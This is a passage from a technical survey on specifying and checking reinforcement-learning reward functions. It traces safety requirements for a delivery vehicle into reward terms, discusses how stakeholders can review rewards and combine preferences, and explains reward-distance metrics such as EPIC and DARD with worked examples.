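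Since the vehicle uses one unit of energy per step, SR1 amounts to a deadline of 250 steps. No reward term refers to energy or time, and the team let training episodes last 500 steps to encourage exploration. Without discounting, a vehicle that arrives at step 400, long after its energy should have run out, earns as much for progress as one that arrives at step 100. In tests, the trained vehicle reached the goal in 60.2 percent of missions and hit the obstacle in 7.56 percent. The remaining 32 percent must have ended because the energy ran out, since a test mission could end in no other way. So the most common failure was the one that no reward term addressed. The missing term may not be the cause, though. The team planned only 500 training episodes at first, and the vehicle may not have learned to navigate well.

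Checking each link against the printed formulas also reveals two errors. The reward formula subtracts penalties that are already negative, so as printed it gives the vehicle 10 points for a collision. The formulas for the final verification swap the codes for reaching the goal and hitting the obstacle, so they require a collision in at least 60 percent of missions. The results suggest that the implementation was correct.

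### What a per-step penalty loses

SR2 prohibits being in an unsafe zone for longer than 20 timesteps. This limit covers all visits combined, because the hazard analysis behind the requirement found a substantial risk to the goods after about 20 timesteps in total. Without a link back to that analysis, an engineer could read SR2 as a limit on each visit, which would allow any number of 20-step visits.

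Even with the right reading, a penalty of 0.1 per step does not express the limit. The 21st step costs the same as the first, although only the 21st breaks the requirement. Compare two vehicles that are otherwise equally good:

| | Steps in unsafe zones | Average penalty | Missions that break SR2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle A | 19 in every mission | −1.9 | None |
| Vehicle B | 0 in half the missions, 32 in the other half | −1.6 | Half |

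The reward function ranks B above A, but only A meets the requirement.

To express the limit, the designer could count the steps and impose one large penalty at the 21st. The reward function can use this count only if it is part of the state, and the agent needs the count too. The delivery vehicle's input is 48 range-sensor readings, which don't include the number of steps it has spent in unsafe zones or the energy it has left. It can't tell its fifth step in a zone from its twentieth, so it can't become more careful as it approaches the limit. Meeting SR2 may therefore require a new input as well as a new reward term.

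*Optimal by Design* (Elrakaiby, Spoletini and Nuseibeh, 2020) describes software that automates this kind of bookkeeping for 14 types of requirement. In one example, a robot waiter must reach a table within four time units of a customer's request. The software adds a countdown to the state when the request arrives, and the robot earns the reward only if it gets there in time. Other requirements apply until some event cancels them, and the software tracks that in the state as well. Shi and Knox's peak acceleration would need similar treatment, because a reward function can't penalise the highest acceleration of a trip unless the state stores the highest value so far.

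### When a limit fits better than a penalty

Imrie and colleagues noticed that SR2 and SR3 can conflict with reaching the goal, since the shortest route may lead through an unsafe zone or close to the obstacle. They describe two ways to handle this. One is to subtract penalties from the reward, as the engineers in the example did. The other is to use a constrained Markov decision process, in which the agent maximises its return while keeping a separate expected cost below a limit.

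SR3 suits this alternative well. If a mission has a cost of 1 when there is a collision and 0 otherwise, the expected cost is the probability of a collision, and the limit is 0.1. The learning algorithm can then adjust the weight of the cost during training until the vehicle stays within the limit. Stakeholders can judge whether a collision in one mission out of ten is acceptable much more easily than they can judge a penalty of 10.

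If the cost for SR2 is the number of steps in unsafe zones and the limit is 20, vehicle B passes because its average is 16, even if some missions exceed the limit. The cost should instead be 1 for each mission with more than 20 steps in unsafe zones. Stakeholders would also have to say how many such missions they could accept, because SR2 as written allows none, and hardly any trained agent could guarantee that.

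With a limit, however, the agent gains nothing by doing better than required. A vehicle with a collision limit of 10 percent and no other penalty may use the whole allowance if that gets it to the goal more often. The staff who recover damaged vehicles would prefer fewer collisions even when the rate is below the limit. A designer can use a limit for a threshold that stakeholders refuse to trade away and a penalty for an outcome they always want less of. Both conditions apply to collisions, so the designer could combine a limit with a penalty.

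### Test results against the requirements

The developers tested the trained vehicle in 1,000 random missions. A separate verification team then ran 500 random missions and 250 that started close to the obstacle. The team used 5,000 more missions to build a simplified model for a model checker.

| | Required | Developers' test | Random missions | Starts near the obstacle | Model checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
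| Reached the goal with energy left | at least 60% | 60.2% | 60.8% | 57.6% | 60.4% |
| Average steps in unsafe zones | at most 20 in any mission | 15.94 | 15.51 | 23.48 | 17.52 |
| Hit the obstacle | at most 10% | 7.56% | 5.4% | 7.6% | 5.8% |

Imrie and colleagues conclude that the vehicle generally met its requirements but failed SR1 and SR2 when it started near the obstacle. They recommend revising the training and test plans.

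The evidence on whether SR1 was met is weak. With 1,000 missions, a result of 60.2 percent is consistent with a true rate of about 57 to 63 percent, and the 57.6 percent near the obstacle could also be due to chance. SR2 applies to every mission, but its results are averages. An average of 15.94 steps doesn't show how many missions exceeded the limit of 20, though an average of 23.48 means that some did. The tests lost the same information as the penalty. If the team had traced SR2 to its test as well as its reward term, they would probably have noticed that they needed to count the missions over the limit.

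### Deriving the reward from ranked requirements

Software can also generate the reward function from the requirements, so nobody has to reconstruct the links later. *HPRS* (Berducci, Aguilar and colleagues, 2025) describes a method for this called hierarchical potential-based reward shaping. The designer labels each requirement as safety, target or comfort, in descending order of priority. For a car on a walled track, the safety requirement is to avoid the walls and the target is to complete a lap. The five comfort requirements are to keep to the centre, stay above a minimum speed, stay below a maximum speed, steer gently and change the controls smoothly.

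Each requirement has a score from 0 to 1 in every state. The program multiplies each score by the scores of all higher-ranked requirements, then adds up the products. Halfway round the track, a car that is clear of the walls and meets all five comfort requirements gets 1 for safety, 0.5 for the target and 5 × 0.5 for comfort, a total of 4. The total is 7 at the end of the lap, and 0 if the car hits a wall. The program uses this total as the potential in potential-based shaping, which adds to a base reward of 1 for reaching the target. A safety violation ends the episode.

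This reward function covers the target through the plain reward and safety through the early ending, but comfort appears only in the shaping. Berducci and colleagues prove that their shaping leaves the best policies unchanged. If so, a jerky lap is as good as a smooth one for a perfect learner, and comfort is a requirement without a true reward term. Their proof assumes no discounting, but the paper lists a discount factor of 0.99 for four of its tasks. With the published formula, an agent then collects about 1 percent of the potential in each step, which acts as a small lasting reward for comfort. The method may therefore improve comfort partly because training departs from the conditions of the proof.

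Berducci and colleagues compared their method with existing hand-written rewards and with a sum that weighted every requirement equally. They tested ten trained agents per task in 50 episodes each. The first three columns of results give the percentage of episodes in which the agent was safe and reached the target. The last two multiply this percentage by the share of time the agent met the comfort requirements.

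| Task | Hand-written | Equal weights | HPRS | Hand-written, with comfort | HPRS, with comfort |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pole on a cart | 78 | 90 | 87 | 75 | 84 |
| Lunar lander | 72 | 91 | 91 | 72 | 89 |
| Two-legged walker | 99 | 40 | 96 | 51 | 48 |
| Two-legged walker, rough ground | 29 | 3 | 85 | 17 | 44 |
| Car on a track | 74 | 69 | 73 | 20 | 33 |
| Car following another | 97 | 73 | 99 | 34 | 46 |
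| Four-legged robot | 96 | 73 | 90 | 23 | 44 |
| Humanoid | 99 | 0 | 74 | 23 | 28 |

The ranking clearly helps on the harder tasks, where equal weights often fail. The results are mixed when HPRS is compared with the hand-written rewards, and the humanoid was safe and successful much less often with HPRS than with the hand-written reward. HPRS outperforms the hand-written rewards when the comparison includes comfort, but those rewards were presumably not designed for these particular comfort requirements.

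To see what the comfort requirements contributed, Berducci and colleagues also trained agents without them. On the track, adding them raised the share of time below the maximum speed from 36 to 99 percent and the share with smooth control from 32 to 70 percent, but lowered the share above the minimum speed from 89 to 48 percent. When the car followed another one, the share of time it kept at least the minimum comfortable distance fell from 85 to 55 percent. Ranking the classes settles conflicts between safety, target and comfort, but not within a class. All the comfort requirements had equal weight, so training improved some at the expense of others without any stakeholder having chosen that trade-off. Following distance arguably belongs under safety, but moving it there would give it priority over reaching the target as well as over comfort.

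### Weights in a fully traced reward function

In *SAT-MARL*, Ritz, Phan and colleagues (2020) wrote one reward term for each requirement of a simulated factory, where up to eight agents carry items between machines. An agent earns 1 for each finished task and loses 0.1 per step. It also loses 0.2 for using a wrong machine, 0.1 for trying to leave the marked paths, 0.4 for a collision and 1 for moving during an emergency signal. If the emergency penalty were 0.05 instead, each term would still trace to a requirement, but an agent would learn to keep moving during the signal, because it would lose 0.05 for moving and avoid losing 0.1 for a step spent waiting.

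Even with the penalty at 1, six agents trained with all the terms from the start obeyed the signal but did not finish their work within the 50-step limit. When Ritz and colleagues introduced some of the penalties only halfway through training, the agents finished in time and still broke few rules. This schedule is temporary shaping, like the crash penalty that grows as a car learns to drive.

Ritz and colleagues also suggest that a requirement that needs no reward term may not belong in the specification. That seems wrong for safety requirements. Agents may avoid collisions without a penalty because the factory has wide aisles, then start colliding if somebody narrows them. The designer could drop the reward term, but the requirement should stay in the table with a note explaining why it has none.

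Automatic translation doesn't determine the weights either. In Elrakaiby and colleagues' framework, the designer still chooses the reward for each requirement by hand. The paper's robot waiter examples all use a reward of 100, whether the robot is taking an order or going to the kitchen to collect food.

The delivery vehicle's penalties likewise make one collision as bad as 100 steps in unsafe zones. A rise of 10 percentage points in the risk of a collision therefore adds the same expected penalty as 10 extra steps in a zone. Collisions endanger the staff who recover the vehicle, while time in the zones endangers the goods, and none of the three requirements specifies how much of one risk to accept to reduce the other. The recovery staff and the owners of the goods, both identified in the trace table, would have to agree on that trade-off.

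## How can stakeholders review a reward function?

The staff who recover damaged delivery vehicles know what a collision means for them, but few could tell from a line of code whether a penalty of 10 is large enough. Ma and colleagues call reward functions an unnatural form of communication for most people, and many of Booth's experts misjudged one with only four numbers. Instead of the code, designers can give stakeholders a specification document, an explanation of what earns reward, or a set of trajectories to compare.

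### What the document should contain

A reviewer needs the discount factor, the time step and the ending conditions as well as the formula. Knox and colleagues had to write to the research groups for missing details on nine of the ten driving papers they studied closely. They suspect that papers with such gaps tend to have more faults in their reward functions, but they did not test this.

Most stakeholders will also need these settings translated into plain language. With ten steps per second, a discount factor of 0.99 means that an event seven seconds away counts about half as much as one happening now. If an episode ends at the first collision, the car receives no penalty for anything it would hit afterwards. A road safety official could object to either statement without knowing any reinforcement learning.

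*Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues, 2022) proposes a fuller document with six sections. *Dynamic Documentation for AI Systems* (2023) describes two of them. "Optimization Intent" covers the performance metrics and how the system might fail. "Institutional Interface" covers the outside organisations the system will deal with and how it will remain accountable to them. Designers also record what they assumed and what evidence would challenge those assumptions.

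Designers update a Reward Report as they observe and change the deployed system. Model cards are an established format for documenting a trained model, but Gilbert and colleagues argue that even a series of them would not explain why the designers chose a particular objective or how the system's effects change as people use it.

"Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning" includes example reports for a chatbot, a game-playing program, a film recommender and a traffic-control project. The examples show that the format suits very different systems, but they don't test whether readers can use it to find faults. A designer who doesn't know about a loophole won't list it among the possible failures, so reviewers still need some way to discover what the reward function encourages.

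### Explaining what earns reward

*An Empirical Study of Reward Explanations With Human-Robot Interaction Applications* (2022) compared ways of explaining reward functions to people. The more features a reward function had, the less well participants understood it and the more mental effort they reported. Showing them the reward information directly worked well at every level of complexity, but showing all or nearly all of it increased mental effort. The next best approach was abstraction, which groups related features. For example, a driving reward might have a single heading for comfort instead of separate terms for acceleration, jerk and steering. Abstraction also reduced mental effort when there were many features.

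Grouping loses detail. *An Information Bottleneck Characterization of the Understanding-Workload Tradeoff in Human-Centered Explainable AI* (Sanneman, Tucker and Shah, 2024) reports experiments on how this affects people's understanding. In one experiment, 51 people saw heat maps that grouped a grid of 25 squares, each with a reward between −1 and 1, into one to eight regions. In another, 47 people saw similar maps in which the reward depended on colour. The researchers calculated each map's distortion, the average squared error from predicting individual rewards from the groups.

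Participants then ranked features by their importance and drew the best route they could find. The score for a route was

1 − (best return − participant's return) / (best return − worst return).

If the best possible route returns 4, the worst returns −6, and the participant's route returns 2, the score is 1 − 2/10 = 0.8. The table gives the rank correlations for each reward function. Complexity here measures how much information about the original features a map retains.

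| Reward function | Distortion and ranking | Distortion and route | Complexity and effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, neighbouring squares similar | −0.97 | −0.63 | 0.23 (not significant) |
| Grid, random values | −0.83 | −0.68 | 0.53 |
| Colours, gradual changes | −0.47 | not significant | 0.24 (not significant) |
| Colours, abrupt changes | −0.40 | not significant | 0.18 (not significant) |

Less distorted maps helped people rank the features in all four cases, but in the colour tasks they did not reliably help people choose better routes. Sanneman (2023), in *Transparent Value Alignment*, similarly distinguishes agreeing with an agent about its reward features and weights from agreeing about the resulting behaviour. A reviewer may understand every weight in a driving reward yet fail to foresee that it ranks a crash above a parked car, so reviewers need to see consequences as well as weights.

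Averages can also hide individual values that reviewers should notice. If seven squares worth 0.5 each share a region with one worth −1, the region's average is 0.31, and the map doesn't show that one square should be avoided. A heading such as "safety" could similarly hide a weak penalty for hitting cyclists. Designers who group terms should let reviewers inspect the terms in each group and point out its extreme values.

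Some explanations show how reward influences a trained agent's choices. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2019) tested two kinds on 124 non-experts. Bars showing the contribution of each type of reward improved understanding significantly only when combined with maps of what the agent was paying attention to. These explanations require a trained agent, so they can't be used in a review before training, but the result suggests that stakeholders may not understand a chart of reward terms without further explanation.

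A designer can also direct reviewers to the terms that most need their attention. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) describes a robot arm that names the features it has too little information about, in terms its user can understand, before asking for new demonstrations. This is meant to spare users from diagnosing the gap by watching the robot. A designer who is unsure about the weight for passenger comfort could likewise tell reviewers and start the review there.

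### How well non-experts read and write rewards

Reviewers only have to read a reward function, and some evidence suggests that reading one is much easier than writing one. Rani, Booth and Sreedharan (2025), in *Goals vs. Rewards*, tested both skills on 30 people recruited online, 21 of whom had never taken an AI course. In the three tasks, a robot moved a suitcase, an arm stacked blocks, and a self-driving car picked up a passenger and charged its battery.

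The study compared two formats for stating an objective. A goal was a list of facts that should be true at the end. A reward function was a table of scores for combinations of a fact and an action, such as 50 points for ending the task while the robot is holding the suitcase. Fifteen participants watched a video of a behaviour and wrote a specification for it in each format. Rani and colleagues computed the best behaviour under each reward table and counted the table as correct if that behaviour matched the video. The other fifteen participants read a correct specification and chose which of three videos showed the behaviour it would produce.

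| Test | Answers in each format | Goals correct | Rewards correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing, main study | 45 | 18% | 47% |
| Writing, videos marked facts that became false | 15 | 73% | 67% |
| Writing, scores for facts without actions, suitcase task only | 15 | 67% | 67% |
| Predicting behaviour | 45 | 93% | 91% |

Participants did poorly with goals in the main study because they often listed facts that were true only partway through, such as the robot holding a suitcase that it later put down. Scores for intermediate steps fit more naturally into a reward table than into a goal. When new videos showed which facts became false, five new participants did about equally well with both formats.

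Rani and colleagues had expected people to do better with goals, and participants strongly preferred them. Writing rewards took about 80 percent longer than writing goals, and participants rated the workload at 12.7 on a scale from 0 to 20, compared with 9.4 for goals. In the prediction test, time and workload did not differ significantly, yet most people said that goals were easier. Stakeholders who say they can't understand a reward table may therefore understand it better than they think.

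The 91 percent is encouraging, but guessing would have given 33 percent, and the tasks were much simpler than driving. They had six or seven facts, four or five actions and no chance events, and the agent could not get stuck in a loop. Participants never had to notice that an agent could collect a bonus repeatedly or that the reward function made a small risk of a crash worth taking. Rani and colleagues call their findings preliminary.

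Designers could use the prediction test as part of a review. They would show stakeholders the reward function and several trajectories, including a crash or a loop, and ask which one earns the most. They can find the correct answer by running the code on each trajectory. If most stakeholders get it wrong, their approval of the formula is weak evidence that it matches their intent.

### Comparing imagined trajectories

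Stakeholders don't need to understand the formula if they only have to say which of two outcomes they prefer. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues built their method, Experience-Free Autonomous Reward Specification (EARS), around such comparisons. It begins with a conversation like a requirements workshop, except that language models play both the stakeholder and the facilitator.

The two models first list objectives that people might have. They then drop any they can't measure from the simulator's readings, and write code for the rest. For pandemic lockdowns, the resulting features might be the share of people who are critically ill, the strictness of the rules and the hospitals' capacity. Preferences between imagined trajectories then set the weights.

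Choosing a few meaningful features is important. In the insulin task, the simulator outputs 96 readings at each step. When the researchers built the imagined trajectories directly from these readings, the TAC (agreement with the intended reward's ranking) fell from 0.74 to 0.44 for one intended reward and from 0.71 to 0.07 for another. Many of the readings were unrelated to any objective, so the program wasted questions on them.

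The researchers also tested whether a good written description could replace the comparisons. One language model read the code of the intended reward and described its terms and trade-offs in detail, probably more precisely than a real stakeholder could. Another model then either wrote a reward function from the description or used the description to answer the comparisons in EARS. The table gives the TAC for five of the six intended rewards, averaged over three runs.

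| Task | What the intended reward measures | Code written from the description | EARS with the same description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pandemic | Illness, strictness and changes of rules | 0.58 | 0.71 |
| Insulin | Mainly health risks | 0.21 | 0.84 |
| Insulin | Treatment cost and risk of death | 0.84 | 0.95 |
| Highway | Speed and safe distances | 0.17 | 0.20 |
| Highway | Average speed | 1.00 | 0.97 |

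A detailed description was enough when the objective was simple, such as average speed. For insulin and health risks, adding a description raised the TAC only from 0.16 to 0.21, well within the variation between runs, while comparisons based on the same text reached 0.84. Comparisons did not help with speed and safe distances on the highway. With a less detailed description of that reward, EARS did worse than writing the code directly.

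The sixth intended reward adds a political penalty to the pandemic task for tightening the rules when infections are low. EARS reached only 0.32 with the detailed description, and writing the code directly did worse. With 2,000 comparisons generated from the intended reward, including some random errors, EARS reached 0.73. The features could therefore represent this objective much better than the model did from the text.

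The description of that reward is accurate but hard to read. It equates one unit of the political penalty with one unit of the proportion of people who are critically ill, and a proportion of one is the whole population. The formula therefore penalizes tightening the rules by one stage when nobody is infected as much as having everyone critically ill for one step. A health official might approve the description without noticing this, but would hardly prefer having everyone critically ill if asked to choose between the two.

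No human stakeholders took part in these experiments. The same language model, Gemini 3, played both the stakeholder and the facilitator. It also answered each description-based comparison three times, and the majority answer was used. Some imagined trajectories may be physically impossible, and Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say that only a study with experts in the field could show whether people can reason about them.

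The number of comparisons is another obstacle. The experiments with preferences from the intended reward used 1,000 or 2,000, and at 30 seconds each, 2,000 would take a person nearly 17 hours. Human reviewers would also need to see the list of objectives that the models dropped as unmeasurable. If loneliness during a lockdown is on that list, comparing the remaining features will not restore it.

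### When reviewers give different answers

People disagree even about trajectories they can watch. Ma and colleagues asked ten people who knew Gran Turismo to compare pairs of agents playing it, using the same instruction about winning fairly that the researchers had given their system. At least two people judged each pair, and they agreed 78.5 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected by chance.

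A model that can interpret video agreed with the people 74.1 percent of the time when given both the footage and the recorded data from each race. It agreed 71.5 percent of the time when given only the data and 63.0 percent when given only the video, although the people had judged from video. Such a model could screen many pairs, but its judgements depend on what the designer shows it.

A simple calculation helps to interpret the human figure. Suppose that every pair has a usual answer and that each person gives it with probability q, independently of the others. Two people then agree with probability

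q² + (1 − q)²,

which equals 0.785 when q is about 0.88. A reward function that always matched the usual answer would still disagree with any one reviewer on about 12 percent of pairs. Ma and colleagues treat the agreement between people as an upper limit for the model, but on these assumptions a perfect judge would agree with individual reviewers 88 percent of the time.

The same calculation can help decide how many reviewers to ask. The majority of three people would give the usual answer about 96 percent of the time, compared with 88 percent for one person. Pairs on which reviewers still disagree make poor acceptance tests, so Knox and colleagues check preference orders only where people agree.

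Reviewers may disagree because they want different things, though the discussion so far has treated disagreement as error. If one person admires an aggressive overtaking move and another considers it unsporting, a vote overrules one of them without correcting a mistake. Designers can distinguish the two cases by showing each reviewer some pairs twice. Reviewers who change their answers are unsure or can't see what matters. If two reviewers disagree and each gives the same answer again, they probably want different things. Vague criteria make the cases harder to tell apart. For example, the two raters of simulated robots agreed less about naturalness than about whether the robot had completed its task.

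### When stakeholders want different things

The two insulin rewards in the EARS experiments show how much stakeholders' interests can differ. The formula that emphasises health penalises blood sugar above or below about 139 milligrams per decilitre, as well as each dose of insulin. The formula that emphasises cost penalises insulin, blood sugar below 70 and death, but not high blood sugar. If a patient's blood sugar stays at 300, the health formula deducts about 30 points per step. The cost formula deducts nothing unless the patient receives insulin, so it ranks leaving the patient untreated above treatment as long as the patient survives. Someone who pays for the insulin but not for later complications might accept that ranking, but the patient would not.

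Conflicts also arise with people who never use the system. Gilbert and colleagues mention Los Gatos, California, where routing software sent drivers along a short cut that worked for a few cars but congested suburban roads when many took it. A panel made up only of drivers could have compared hundreds of routes without anyone mentioning the residents.

Sometimes the groups don't need to share a reward function. Knox and colleagues point out that the weight each stakeholder deserves can differ between vehicles, and even for the same car in regions with different driving cultures. The ideal might be several reward functions, or one that takes the context as an input. Neither option resolves a conflict between a passenger and the residents of the street the car is driving on.

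Voting is an obvious way to combine judgements, but it can produce a ranking that no reward function can represent. Suppose that a taxi can take a short cut through a residential street, a slow main road or a toll motorway:

| Stakeholder | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passengers, who pay the toll | Short cut | Main road | Motorway |
| Residents, who live near the motorway exit | Main road | Motorway | Short cut |
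| Taxi company, which wants quick trips | Motorway | Short cut | Main road |

Two of the three groups prefer the short cut to the main road, two prefer the main road to the motorway, and two prefer the motorway to the short cut. To match these majority preferences, a reward function would have to give the short cut a higher return than the main road, the main road a higher return than the motorway, and the motorway a higher return than the short cut, which is impossible. Asking the groups to reconsider might not remove this cycle, known as Condorcet's paradox, because each group's own ranking is consistent.

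Other voting rules have problems of their own. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that, with three or more options, a rule cannot meet all of the following conditions unless one person's preferences always decide the outcome:

- It produces a consistent ranking whatever people's preferences are.
- It follows any preference that everyone shares.
- It ranks two options using only people's rankings of those two.

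Averaging the stakeholders' reward functions avoids cycles because it uses the strength of preferences as well as their order, but the designer then has to compare strengths between people. At a blood sugar of 69, the health formula subtracts about 26 points and the cost formula about 0.13, before counting insulin. Adding them would give the health formula about 200 times as much influence over low readings. Multiplying the cost formula by 200 would change the sum greatly without changing how that formula ranks treatments. The formulas don't determine the right multiplier, which depends on a judgement about whose interests matter and how much.

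Expressing every outcome in money gives the reward function a common unit, but how much people will pay for an outcome depends on what they can afford. Stakeholders can also agree on limits, such as a maximum collision rate, and use weights only for the remaining trade-offs. If they disagree about the limits, someone has to decide them.

In the driving projects whose design history Knox and colleagues learned, the designers tuned the weights themselves. Gilbert, Dean and colleagues (2022) argue in *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* that specifying rewards often amounts to a public policy decision, and that designers need policymakers' help with it. They recommend making Reward Reports part of outside oversight in safety-critical fields, so that third parties can audit design choices, opponents can challenge them in court and stakeholders can affirm them. Their proposal is aimed at trade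 regulators, standards agencies and civil society organisations.

A regulator or a court can overrule a developer, while a civil society organisation can usually only press for a change. The timing of a review also matters, because lawsuits tend to follow harm. *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* traces the distinctive risks of reinforcement learning to the initial specification and calls for attention to them at the design stage. For an insulin controller, that would mean choosing a body with authority over both the hospital and whoever pays for treatment, and giving it the reward function before training starts.

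## What do metrics that need a known correct reward measure?

Once the responsible body has approved one reward function, a designer can compare later ones with it by computer, without asking anyone to rank trajectories again. Since 2020, researchers have published several metrics for this. Each calculates the distance between a reward function and a reference reward, which people already accept as correct. The distance should be small if both would lead an agent to behave the same way. Most of this research concerns rewards learned from data, but the calculations work equally well on hand-written code.

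### Why raw differences mislead

Suppose a delivery vehicle is always at either its depot or a customer's house. In each step it can stay or drive to the other place. The reference reward is 4 for driving from the depot to the customer, which counts as a delivery, and 0 for everything else. The discount factor is 0.5, and the best policy is to drive back and forth.

We can compare this reward function with two others. The first is a copy with potential-based shaping, which leaves the optimal policies unchanged. Its potential is 0 at the depot and 4 at the customer's house. The second is faulty because it gives 4 for every step that ends at the customer's house, so its best policy is to drive there once and park.

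| Step | Reference | Shaped copy | Faulty reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay at the depot | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Drive to the customer | 4 | 6 | 4 |
| Drive back to the depot | 0 | −4 | 0 |
| Stay at the customer's house | 0 | −2 | 4 |

Comparing the columns by Euclidean distance, the square root of the summed squared differences, makes the harmless change look worse than the harmful one. The shaped copy is 4.9 from the reference, while the faulty reward is 4 from it.

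Scale causes the same problem. Multiplying the reference reward by 100 doesn't change how it ranks policies, but the result is at a distance of 396 from the original. Conversely, *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) points out that a reward function and its opposite can be as close as you like if all their values are tiny.

### How EPIC removes shaping and scale

Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, introduced a metric that ignores both kinds of change, called EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison). It begins by rewriting each reward function in a standard, or canonical, form:

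C(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γM(s′) − M(s) − γM

M(s) is the average reward for a step out of state s, with the action and next state drawn at random, and M also averages over all starting states. If a designer raises the potential of state s, the reward for every step out of s falls by that amount, and so does M(s), so subtracting M(s) cancels the change. The term γM(s′) likewise cancels a change in the next state's potential, and the last term removes any constant.

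In the reference reward, the average reward is 2 for steps from the depot, 0 for steps from the customer's house and 1 overall. A delivery therefore has a canonical reward of 4 + 0.5 × 0 − 2 − 0.5 × 1 = 1.5. In the shaped copy, the same three averages are 3, −3 and 0, so the canonical reward of a delivery is 6 + 0.5 × (−3) − 3 − 0.5 × 0, which is also 1.5.

| Step | Reference | Shaped copy | Faulty reward |
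|---|---|---|---|
| Stay at the depot | −1.5 | −1.5 | −2 |
| Drive to the customer | 1.5 | 1.5 | 2 |
| Drive back to the depot | 0.5 | 0.5 | −2 |
| Stay at the customer's house | −0.5 | −0.5 | 2 |

The next step is to calculate the Pearson correlation, ρ, between two canonical columns over a sample of transitions (single steps from one state to another). Multiplying a column by a positive number doesn't affect ρ, so scale drops out. The EPIC distance is

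D = √((1 − ρ)/2),

which is 0 for equivalent rewards, about 0.71 for unrelated ones and 1 for opposites.

The shaped copy has a ρ of 1 and a distance of 0. For the faulty reward, each column averages zero, so ρ is the sum of the products divided by the lengths of the two columns:

ρ = (3 + 3 − 1 − 1) / (√5 × √16) = 4/8.94 = 0.447

The distance is therefore √(0.553/2) = 0.53.

The same numbers show where the two rewards disagree. Once each column is divided by its length, about 95 percent of the squared difference comes from the two steps that start at the customer's house. The faulty reward goes wrong there by making parking better than going back for another delivery. Stakeholders would probably learn more from a short list of the steps where the rewards differ most than from the figure of 0.53.

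### How well EPIC predicts the results of training

Gleave and colleagues prove that EPIC distance puts an upper limit on regret, the return under the reference reward that an agent loses by following the best policy for the other reward. From the depot, shuttling has a return of 5.33 and parking after one delivery has a return of 4, so the regret is 1.33. The theorem's upper limit here is more than 130, although no policy can lose more than 5.33. The theorem guarantees that regret approaches zero as the distance does, but it isn't useful for estimating the loss at a distance like 0.53.

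In one experiment, a point had to move around a wall to reach a goal. Gleave and colleagues measured the distance from the reference reward to four learned rewards and to Mirage, a reward they had designed to fool the metric. They measured these distances on transitions sampled from random movement, an expert policy and a mixture of the two. They then trained agents on each reward and scored the agents with the reference reward.

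| Reward function | Distance, random sample | Distance, expert sample | Distance, mixed sample | Return after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | −5.2 |
| Learned from reward labels | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.03 | −5.5 |
| Learned from preferences | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.06 | −5.6 |
| Learned from demonstrations, states only | 0.57 | 0.52 | 0.40 | −27.3 |
| Learned from demonstrations, states and actions | 0.78 | 0.93 | 0.89 | −30.7 |
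| Mirage | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.40 | −30.4 |

Learned rewards with a small distance from the correct reward also had good returns, whichever sample was used. The pattern held for new agents trained after the wall was moved.

Mirage matches the reference everywhere except near one spot on the far side of the wall, where it gives a higher reward than at the goal. Random movement rarely reaches that spot, and the expert has no reason to go there. On samples from either one, Mirage had a smaller EPIC distance to the reference than any learned reward, but agents trained on it did about as badly as those trained on the worst reward. The mixed sample exposed the fault because it contained trajectories that went round the wall and then strayed from the goal. So a designer who computes EPIC only on good trajectories could miss a loophole.

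EPIC can also reveal differences that would not show up in training. In a small grid, two reward functions had the same best route as long as every move succeeded, so an agent trained under those conditions would have behaved the same way with either. If the agent might slip, the best route under one of them was a detour around a heavily penalised cell. The EPIC distance between the two functions was 0.27.

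Comparing whole-episode returns is simpler, but in another task it gave a distance of 0.56 between two equivalent hand-written rewards. Episodes in that task began in different states, and shaping shifts the return by an amount that depends on the starting state.

### Leaving out impossible transitions

EPIC draws the two states of a transition independently, so many of the pairs in its averages could never occur. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos, 2025) gives the example of a 10 × 10 grid, which has at least 10,000 combinations of a state, an action and a next state. An agent that moves one cell at a time can make fewer than 400 of them.

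*Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues, 2022) argues that this makes EPIC unreliable for learned rewards. A reward model's training data contains no examples of a home robot teleporting across a room, so the reward it assigns to that event is arbitrary. The paper's metric, DARD (Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance), uses a model of the environment to sample next states that can follow from the current one. One of its averages still includes some impossible transitions, but they are much closer to real ones than EPIC's.

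One test used a reward that matched a shaped copy of the reference on possible transitions and returned random noise on impossible ones. An agent could never tell this reward from the shaped copy, because it only encounters possible transitions. EPIC gave the reward a distance from the reference of 0.64 in a task where the agent dodges bouncing balls and 0.53 in a task where a robot arm reaches for a target. DARD gave 0 in both.

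EPIC also misranked two rewards in the arm task. It put a reward learned from preferences slightly closer to the reference (0.165) than one learned from reward labels (0.182), but agents trained on them had returns of 33 and 82, respectively. DARD ranked them correctly, but its distances of 0.064 and 0.050 were close together given the large difference in returns. In the ball task, an agent trained on a reward with a DARD distance of 0.110 lost only about a tenth of its return. Distances like these can rank candidates for one task, but a fixed pass mark for all tasks would make little sense.

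Hand-written code can return absurd values for a teleport, though not noise. If a formula calculates speed from the change in position, a jump of 100 metres in a tenth of a second counts as 1,000 metres per second. A penalty on the square of the speed would then be 2,500 times the penalty at 20 metres per second. Such values could dominate EPIC's averages, a problem DARD largely avoids.

However, Wulfe and colleagues found it poorly suited to tasks with short time steps and smooth rewards, such as the negative distance to a goal. In these tasks, the transitions it compares all earn nearly the same reward, so noise can outweigh the real differences.

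### What STARC proves

Skalse and colleagues wanted a distance that rises and falls with how much can go wrong. Their stricter notion of regret covers every pair of policies, not just the best ones. When the new reward ranks policy B at least as high as policy A, they measure how much worse B can be under the reference reward, as a share of the gap between the best and worst possible returns.

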